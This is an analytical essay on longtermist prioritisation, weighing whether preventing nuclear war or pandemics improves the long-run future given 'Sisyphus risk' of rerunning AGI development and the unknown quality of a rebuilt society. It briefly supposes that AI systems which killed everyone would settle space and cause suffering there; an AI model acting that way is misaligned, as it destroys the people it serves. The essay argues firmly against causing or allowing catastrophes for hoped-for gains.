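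If one nuclear war in ten leaves no survivors, such wars increase expected future suffering only if the futures with survivors contain, on average, over 11% more suffering than the future in which war was prevented. If one pandemic in five leaves no survivors, the threshold for pandemics is 25%. Now suppose that either disaster raises the chance of a reckless AGI race from 40% to 60%, and that a race doubles future suffering. Expected suffering in the futures with survivors is then 14% higher than if the disaster had been prevented. Preventing the war would therefore reduce expected future suffering, while preventing the pandemic would increase it.

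Tomasik expects most AI systems that killed everyone would still settle space for their own purposes and cause suffering there, so human extinction in such cases would not prevent that suffering. He also thought another species might replace humans and settle space after some kinds of extinction, but gave this only about a 10% chance.

Few people hold the pure view. MacAskill estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. At a weight of 10, a future with 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering is worth 50, so extinction would be a loss. If the suffering rises to 15 units, the value falls to −50. People who use different weights can therefore disagree about whether survival is good but still agree that, if humanity survives, a crueller society would be worse.

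### What could go wrong during the recovery

The hopeful arguments barely cover the dangers survivors would face before they could benefit from any lessons or extra time. Besides the danger that AGI would lock in temporarily worse values, Denkenberger mentions in a reply to OscarD that the world might become more vulnerable to global totalitarianism, which could then become permanent.

The danger from worse values is greatest when the delay is short, which is also when extra time helps least. If the delay lasted 20 years, survivors would have little chance to become wiser than people are today.

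A long delay also has dangers. Beckstead noted that people can keep using and spreading existing technology after they stop inventing anything new, so survivors might still have nuclear or biological weapons. If those weapons had a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe, a 300-year recovery would add a risk of about 6%. That would cancel the benefit of the warning in the earlier example, where greater care raised the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from 80% to 85%.

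The case for a better rebuilt society is therefore strongest when we have good evidence that the threatened society is about to become a permanent dictatorship, and we have no such evidence about the world as a whole today. For a war in the next few years, the most serious argument is that survivors would have more time before AGI. This argument succeeds only if their values recover faster than their technology. Warnings and knowledge of the first attempt could make survivors safer, but a careful society can still be cruel, so a lower risk of existential catastrophe would not by itself make Vr larger than Vs.

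## How the sign changes the importance of catastrophic risk

A setback such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic can change both the risk of existential catastrophe and how good the long-run future would be if we avoid one. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing setbacks has to combine these two effects. The change in risk is simpler, so we begin by assuming that a society that avoided the setback and one that rebuilt after it would have equally good futures, provided they avoided existential catastrophe.

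### Facing the same danger twice

Let p be the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe on its first run through the development of advanced AI. If humanity survives, let q be the probability of a later setback that forces people to develop AI again. MacAskill's simplest model gives the second run the same risk as the first. Humanity can fail on the first run, or it can survive that run, suffer a setback and fail on the next one. The total risk is:

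p + (1 − p)qp

The part after the plus sign is the Sisyphus risk. MacAskill took his value of p from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which put existential risk over the next century at about one in six, or 17%. If the chance of a setback is 10%, the Sisyphus risk is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 1.4%, and the total rises to about 18.4%.

The increase is proportionally much larger for dangers that rarely kill everyone. Ord thought nuclear war had only a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly. MacAskill supposed there was also a 5% chance of a nuclear war that caused a setback after AGI, and a 10% risk on the next run. Multiplying these adds 0.5%, which raises the risk from nuclear war to about 0.6%, six times Ord's figure. MacAskill left out the chance that humanity fails on the first run and never reaches such a war. Including it would lower the total to about 0.5%.

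Ord's direct estimate for engineered pandemics was already 3.3%, so an extra percentage point matters less for them. A commenter on MacAskill's essay thought the argument would add almost nothing to the importance of climate change, because a society with superintelligence would almost certainly solve it. All these setback probabilities are only illustrations.

A second run could also end in a setback, and so could a third. Let E be the total chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe. Each run has a probability p of ending in one, and a probability (1 − p)q of ending in a setback that leaves humanity where it started, still facing E. So E = p + (1 − p)qE, and solving for E gives:

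E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

With MacAskill's figures, E is 18.5%, so allowing for repeated setbacks adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the chance of a setback were 50%, E would be 29%.

On existential grounds alone, making each run safer is usually more valuable than preventing setbacks. MacAskill found that when p and q are both 10%, lowering p by one percentage point reduces E ten times as much as lowering q by one point, because p affects every run, while q matters only through the extra runs it causes. If p is 50%, the ratio falls to 3.6. These ratios leave out cost, so preventing setbacks could still be the better use of money if it were cheap enough.

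The rerun may also be more or less dangerous than the first run. If its risk is p2, Sisyphus risk becomes (1 − p)q × p2. MacAskill thinks the present world is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, so he expects the rerun to be riskier. In his example, the risk is 5% now and 20% on the rerun. With a 10% chance of a setback, Sisyphus risk is then about 2%, or about 40% of the first-run risk. If the risk were 20% now and 5% on the rerun, with the same chance of a setback, Sisyphus risk would be only 0.4%.

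### Would survivors still know how to align AI?

The value of p2 depends partly on how much the survivors' descendants know about alignment. MacAskill expects most of this knowledge to disappear, because few people have it and electronic storage decays. Saving an aligned system itself would be harder still, because it would need compatible chips, operating systems and other programs, some of which won't run without contacting a company's server. The software company GitHub has stored code in the Arctic on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. Survivors might not have the equipment to read more experimental media, such as quartz glass or DNA.

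Several readers of his essay thought this was too pessimistic. One pointed out that information can outlast the devices that hold it, because people can easily copy it to new ones, just as human DNA has outlasted the people who carried it in the distant past. A few gigabytes of research papers would be lost only if all the old storage devices failed before survivors could make new ones. Another reader argued that a civilisation close to building AGI would have good tools for recovering data from old drives.

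Survivors could also rediscover how to align AI. Some of today's alignment methods closely resemble the methods that make AI systems capable. For example, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for producing good results, for both purposes. Nobody yet knows whether such methods are enough to align superintelligence. If they are, any society able to build it would probably know how to align it, and p2 would be low whether or not old records survived.

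MacAskill's pessimism is most convincing for a collapse that leaves people without working computers for generations. Copying would stop, and the last drives would fail long before anyone could read them. He suggests printing the most important findings on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal and storing them in several places. If p and q are both 10%, a record that lowered p2 from 10% to 5% would reduce total existential risk by 0.45 percentage points. That would be a large benefit for a small printing cost, but survivors would have to find the record, understand it and take it seriously.

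### Adding the quality of the future

Now suppose that the saved and rebuilt societies would have futures of different value. For a society that has survived AGI and would face no further existential risk without the setback, prevention is worth p2Vs + (1 − p2)(Vs − Vr), as derived earlier. Let p2 be 10% and Vs be 0.40, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. The existential term is then 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.04, whatever the rebuilt society is like. The trajectory term depends on Vr:

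| Value of the rebuilt society's future (Vr) | Existential term | Trajectory term | Total long-run benefit of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.04 | +0.054 | 0.094 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.44 | 0.04 | −0.04 | about 0 |
| 0.46 | 0.04 | −0.054 | −0.014 |

If the rebuilt society's future is worth 0.06 less than the saved society's, the trajectory term more than doubles the benefit of prevention, but if it is worth 0.06 more, prevention makes the long-run future slightly worse.

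The total is zero when Vs equals (1 − p2)Vr, so the break-even value is:

Vr = Vs / (1 − p2)

In this example that is 0.40 / 0.9, or about 0.44. The rebuilt society's future would have to be 11% better than the saved society's to make up for the danger of developing AGI again. It would have to be 25% better if p2 were 20%, and twice as good if p2 were 50%. If survivors had kept good records and p2 were only 5%, about 5% better would be enough. The safer it would be to develop AGI a second time, the more the case for prevention depends on which society would have the better future.

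The difference in quality also affects how much good preventing setbacks does compared with making the first run safer. Suppose p, q and p2 are all 10% and only one setback can happen. When Vr equals Vs, lowering p by one point does as much good as lowering q by 11 points, which is close to MacAskill's ratio. That falls to less than 5 points when Vr is 0.34, and less than 2 when Vr is 0.20. If survivors would build a much worse society, preventing setbacks could therefore compete with work on the risks of AI itself, even if setbacks almost never caused extinction.

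### Setbacks before AGI

If the catastrophe would happen before AGI, a society that avoids it still faces the risk of developing AGI. If that society's risk (p1) and the survivors' risk (p2) are both 10%, the existential term, (p2 − p1)Vs, is zero. The trajectory term is still +0.054 or −0.054, so its sign determines whether prevention improves the long-run future. Prevention now makes that future worse if the rebuilt society would be any better than the saved one, whereas before it had to be more than 11% better.

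The two risks would probably not be exactly equal, because p2 includes the possibility that survivors might never regain advanced technology. If they have a 3% chance of never recovering, and face the same 10% risk from AGI if they do recover, p2 is 12.7%, and the rebuilt society's future must be about 3% better to break even. With MacAskill's figures of 5% for the present world and 20% for the rerun, that future must be 19% better. But if the catastrophe made survivors so careful that their total risk fell to 5%, while the present world's risk was 10%, the rebuilt society's future could be 5% worse and still break even.

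For the same levels of risk, a setback after AGI does more existential damage than one before it, because it forces people to repeat a danger they had already survived. One of MacAskill's commenters made this point in terms of expected value. If the future has expected value V once humanity has survived the transition to AGI, and the transition carries a 10% existential risk, then the world before the transition is worth only 0.9V. Protecting the world therefore becomes more valuable after each such danger humanity survives.

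### How high to rank disasters that leave survivors

Beckstead's dual focus on extinction and lesser catastrophes depends on the sign of the effect on survivors' futures more than his post for GiveWell makes clear. In the earlier example, pandemics that leave survivors are as serious for the long run as pandemics that kill everybody, because they are fifty times as likely and have a one-in-fifty chance of causing permanent loss. If the survivors who recover also have futures 2% less valuable than they would have been without the pandemic, the smaller pandemics become about twice as serious as the larger ones. If those futures are 2% more valuable, the benefit cancels almost all of the long-run loss from the smaller pandemics. Beckstead expected the effect to be harmful, so his conclusion follows from his beliefs, but a reader who expects even a small improvement might not accept it.

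He also mentioned reasons for a dual focus that don't depend on the rebuilt society. Governments and the public may be more willing to support work on disasters they consider likely, and it may be easier to plan for a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions than for one that kills everyone. People who are unsure whether the long run should dominate their decisions also have reason to care about more common disasters.

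Carl Shulman, who has written widely on catastrophic risk, agreed with most of Beckstead's argument but pointed out in the comments that the total harm from a danger doesn't show how much good the next dollar would do. Most institutions give no extra attention to the worst versions of a disaster, and Shulman noted that there was almost no scientific literature on nuclear winter or the most extreme climate scenarios. Preventing extinction might therefore be a better use of extra money even if lesser catastrophes were just as important overall. For example, if the benefit of each extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, a problem that is twice as important as another but has ten times the funding offers a fifth as much benefit per extra dollar.

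Beckstead replied that the lesser catastrophes were about as neglected as those that might kill everyone. Engineered pandemics of either kind got very little attention. Nuclear winter was a partial exception, but governments and donors already spent a lot on the main way to prevent it, which was avoiding war between the United States and Russia. He thought Shulman's point applied best to shelters that could help humanity recover from a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone, though his own research had found limited room for more work on them. Shulman agreed that neglect was only one of several factors to multiply together.

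Because of Sisyphus risk, MacAskill thinks that people who care about the long run should rank pandemics and nuclear war higher than they do now, and that donors have more reason to save some money for use after AGI. A commenter replied that AGI might create so much wealth that today's savings would hardly matter, and that a collapse could destroy them.

He also sees a modest argument for concentrating power in one trusted coalition, since that could make setbacks less likely. The trajectory effect makes this argument harder to accept if the saved society is valuable because it is free. Suppose a dominant power would lower the chance of a setback from 10% to 5%. With Vs at 0.40, Vr at 0.34 and p2 at 10%, the reduction is worth about 0.005. Tighter control would cancel that gain if it made the saved society just 1.2% less valuable, and the imaginary world government in *Beyond Existential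 Risk* made civilisation 5% less valuable.

### Models of repeated recovery

In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, the pseudonymous forum author Arepo tries to estimate how much a collapse would harm humanity's prospects. In the model, civilisation moves between a few states: preindustrial, industrial, a "time of perils" in which people have weapons that could destroy civilisation, settlement of several planets, and settlement of other star systems. Each state has some probability of leading to each of the others or to extinction. Civilisation can collapse and recover many times, not just once, before it dies out or reaches other stars.

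Each recovery may be harder than the last, because earlier civilisations would have burned the most accessible fossil fuels. Arepo also expects phosphorus, an essential fertiliser, to run short around the second or third recovery. If so, a nuclear war that destroys resources could do more long-run harm than a pandemic that leaves them in place. Saving resources for later civilisations could also matter more than speeding up a single recovery.

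Even small delays could matter in this model. In one of Arepo's examples, humanity has a 0.2% chance of collapse each year during the time of perils. An economic depression that prolongs this period by ten years adds about a 2% chance of collapse. If a collapse would reduce the chance of long-term success by 20%, the depression reduces the future's expected value by about 0.4%.

Arepo later built two calculators, described in *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, which estimate the chance that humanity will eventually settle other star systems. The harm of a setback is how much it lowers that chance, as a share of the harm of extinction. David Denkenberger, who warned in his reply to OscarD that AGI could lock in temporarily worse values, also supplied estimates.

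| Source of the estimates | Cost of falling to preindustrial technology | Cost of falling to early industrial technology |
|---|---|---|
| Arepo, simple calculator | 56% | 48% |
| Arepo, full calculator, pessimistic | 44% | 35% |
| Arepo, full calculator, optimistic | 17% | 2% |
| Denkenberger, full calculator | 27% | 9% |

Arepo considered the pessimistic estimates closer to a best guess, but warned readers not to take any of these numbers too seriously. Another forum user, who disagreed with the whole approach, thought that extinction and permanent collapse were both extremely unlikely without advanced AI, and that the number of lives saved would be a good enough measure of what prevention achieves.

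The calculators cover only the existential effect, because they treat every civilisation that reaches other stars as equally valuable. Arepo says the models leave out changes in values after a catastrophe, but calls this a "really important question". Adding a modest trajectory effect can change the size or even the sign of the result. On Denkenberger's estimates, humanity has a 62% chance of reaching the stars now and a 57% chance after falling to early industrial technology. If the rebuilt civilisation's future would be 10% less valuable, the loss from the fall roughly doubles, from about 8% of the loss from extinction to 17%. If it would be 10% more valuable, the fall becomes slightly beneficial.

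The same problem affects comparisons between causes. Arepo gives the example of someone who thinks a nuclear war would reduce the chance of reaching the stars by 51%, and who is twice as likely to prevent such a war as to prevent extinction from AI. According to *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, this person should work on nuclear war, since twice 51% is slightly more than 100%. But if the survivors' future would be just 5% more valuable, nuclear war would destroy only about 49% of the expected value, and working on AI would be slightly better.

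### Estimates of lost long-term potential

Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters, also uses a different method, estimating directly how much of the future's value a catastrophe would destroy. He previously modelled the chance of recovery, but switched to this broader measure because a catastrophe could also lead to worse values or global totalitarianism. The estimate therefore combines the existential and trajectory effects in one number.

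*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers disasters that stop electricity and industry worldwide, such as an extreme solar storm or a coordinated cyber attack. Attendees at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, answered a poll after a talk on the subject. Their average estimate was that such a disaster would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 16%. The estimate by Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers, averaged 7%.

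People disagree much more about nuclear war. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which researchers on global catastrophes estimated that a full-scale war would reduce the future's value by an average of 42%. ALLFED sent the survey to 32 people, and only a quarter replied, including two of the paper's authors. Sandberg's estimate was again about 7%. The organisation 80,000 Hours had suggested 30%.

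Based on these numbers, both papers favour preparing for disasters. The survey-based version of the nuclear model gives an 84% chance that the last dollar of a $100 million programme on foods that need little sunlight would do more for the long-run future than a dollar spent on AI safety, and Sandberg's estimates give a 93% chance. ALLFED does this kind of work, so its researchers have an interest in the result, though Sandberg's more cautious estimates of the damage gave a similar one.

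We can't tell from either result whether the rebuilt society would be worse. The conference poll offered four ranges of loss, from under 0.1% up to 100%, and no option for an improved future. A respondent who expected survivors to build a better world could only choose the smallest loss. Denkenberger and colleagues replaced each answer with a single number near the middle of its range. Half of the respondents chose the highest range, 10% to 100%, which the researchers recorded as a 30% loss. The estimates are a useful record of how much harm some informed people expect, but the conference poll assumed that the effect would be negative, which is the point in dispute.

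### Acting without knowing the sign

We can handle this uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities. In the example of a setback after AGI, suppose Vr is equally likely to be 0.34 or 0.46. The two trajectory terms cancel, so prevention is worth 0.04 on average, the same as if we had ignored trajectory impact. Prevention makes the long-run future worse in expectation only if the probability that the rebuilt society would be better exceeds 87%. For a setback before AGI, that threshold falls to 50% if both societies face the same risk from AGI.

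The sizes of the possible differences matter as much as their probabilities. Someone might think that the rebuilt society would probably be slightly better, but would have a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that the present world would have avoided. Preventing the catastrophe could then have the higher expected value, even though the rebuilt society would probably be better.

Averaging requires probabilities, and it may be hard to justify any particular ones here. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguished two ways of being ignorant about an action's distant effects. Helping someone across a road may change which people meet and which children they have, with enormous consequences over the centuries. But we have no more reason to expect those consequences to be good than bad, so it seems reasonable to let them cancel out. She called this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness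 is harder to deal with, because we have some reasons to think an action's distant effects would be good and others to think they would be bad, and we don't know how to weigh them.

Preventing a setback is an example of complex cluelessness. Regression to the mean is a reason to expect a worse rebuilt society, while extra time before AGI is a reason to hope for a better one, and nobody has a reliable way to compare the two. Someone might therefore only be willing to say that the chance of a better rebuilt society is between 50% and 95%. In the example of a setback after AGI, the value of prevention would then be between +0.04 and −0.009, so they couldn't tell whether to prevent the setback.

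Some people respond to complex cluelessness by setting aside the effects they can't assess and deciding based on the rest. Others object that this ignores nearly everything at stake. Either way, the distant effects of speeding up AI research, slowing it down or reforming governments are just as hard to weigh as those of preventing disasters. Complex cluelessness therefore gives no reason to move money from preventing nuclear war to any of these.

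Research could help if it changed what people do. In the earlier case, where Vr is equally likely to be 0.34 or 0.46, a donor who could learn the true value before deciding would fund prevention only if Vr were 0.34, for an average benefit of 0.5 × 0.094, or 0.047. Without the information, the donor would fund prevention anyway, for an average benefit of 0.04. Perfect knowledge would therefore be worth 0.007, about a sixth of the value of prevention. Real research would be worth less because it could only reduce the uncertainty. Denkenberger and colleagues make a similar case for spending a little money now to find out whether larger investments are justified.

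Some projects are useful whichever society would be better. Records of alignment methods reduce p2, and records of how courts and elections work might raise Vr. Neither makes a catastrophe much more likely, though people who feel prepared for a disaster may work less hard to prevent it. In Denkenberger and colleagues' survey-based model of nuclear war, this effect cancels about 4% of the benefit of preparing new food sources.

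### Why a better rebuilt society would not justify a catastrophe

If the trajectory term were negative and large enough, preventing a setback would have negative long-run value under the formula. Even then, there are strong reasons to reject the conclusion that we should let such catastrophes happen, or even cause one.

A nuclear war of the kind described at the start would kill more than seven billion people, whereas the benefit to later generations is a guess about a society that nobody has seen. For someone who only adds up expected lives, a tiny improvement in the long-run future could outweigh these deaths, because seven billion is less than a millionth of the 10^16 future lives that Bostrom calculated. But most people and many moral philosophers believe that killing innocent people is wrong even when it would lead to a better outcome. MacAskill himself wrote in *What We Owe the Future*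 that calculations which justify harmful acts by their good consequences are almost never correct in practice.

Letting a catastrophe happen can be nearly as bad as causing one. A government that could stop a pandemic but chose not to, because it hoped the survivors would govern themselves better, would betray the people it exists to protect. But a charity without enough money to prevent every disaster has to choose among them, and an estimate of trajectory impact can reasonably influence whether it funds AI safety or pandemic prevention.

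Even a person who rejected all moral constraints would need much better evidence than anyone has to justify causing a catastrophe. No one could be sure that a disaster large enough to destroy civilisation would leave survivors. If a nuclear war had a 10% chance of killing everyone, as the 2008 survey figures imply, and survivors faced another 10% risk from AGI, p2 would be 19%. To make up for that risk, the rebuilt society's future would have to be 23% better than that of a saved society already past AGI, or 11% better if the saved society still faced a 10% risk of its own. The arguments that a rebuilt society would be better are far too weak to establish such a difference.

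Individuals also make mistakes, and a single mistake could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 100 people have the means to start a deadly pandemic, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it would improve the future. The chance that at least one of them reaches that conclusion is about 87%. Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". They recommend that people give great weight to the judgement of others before acting alone, and almost everyone judges that mass killing would be a disaster.

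There are also better ways to get the benefits of a catastrophe. If people need more time before AGI, governments can agree to slow its development. If a regime is about to make its power permanent, other countries and its own citizens can oppose it. These efforts may fail, but they don't require billions of deaths, and people can reverse them if they prove mistaken.

### Reasons that don't depend on the far future

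Governments already have a strong case for preventing catastrophes, even if they ignore future generations. Ord puts the chance over a century at about 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these disasters is about 17% in a century, or 1.85% in a decade. If each would kill at least five of every nine people alive, an average person has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. For an American, that is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

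Suppose the United States could lower the chance of such a disaster over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points by spending $400 billion on vaccines, laboratory safety, arms control and AI safety research. With about 330 million Americans, that would save roughly 183,000 American lives in expectation (330 million × 5/9 × 0.001). US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At that value, the benefit is at least $1.8 trillion, more than four times the cost. The benefit would still exceed the cost if the programme reduced the risk by only a quarter as much.

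This calculation leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born. Disagreement about the value of the rebuilt society could change how much a country should spend beyond the amount calculated, but it gives no reason to spend less. It also affects projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges stocked to help civilisation recover. A refuge raises the chance of a rebuilt society without preventing the catastrophe, so it is worth more the better we expect that society to be.
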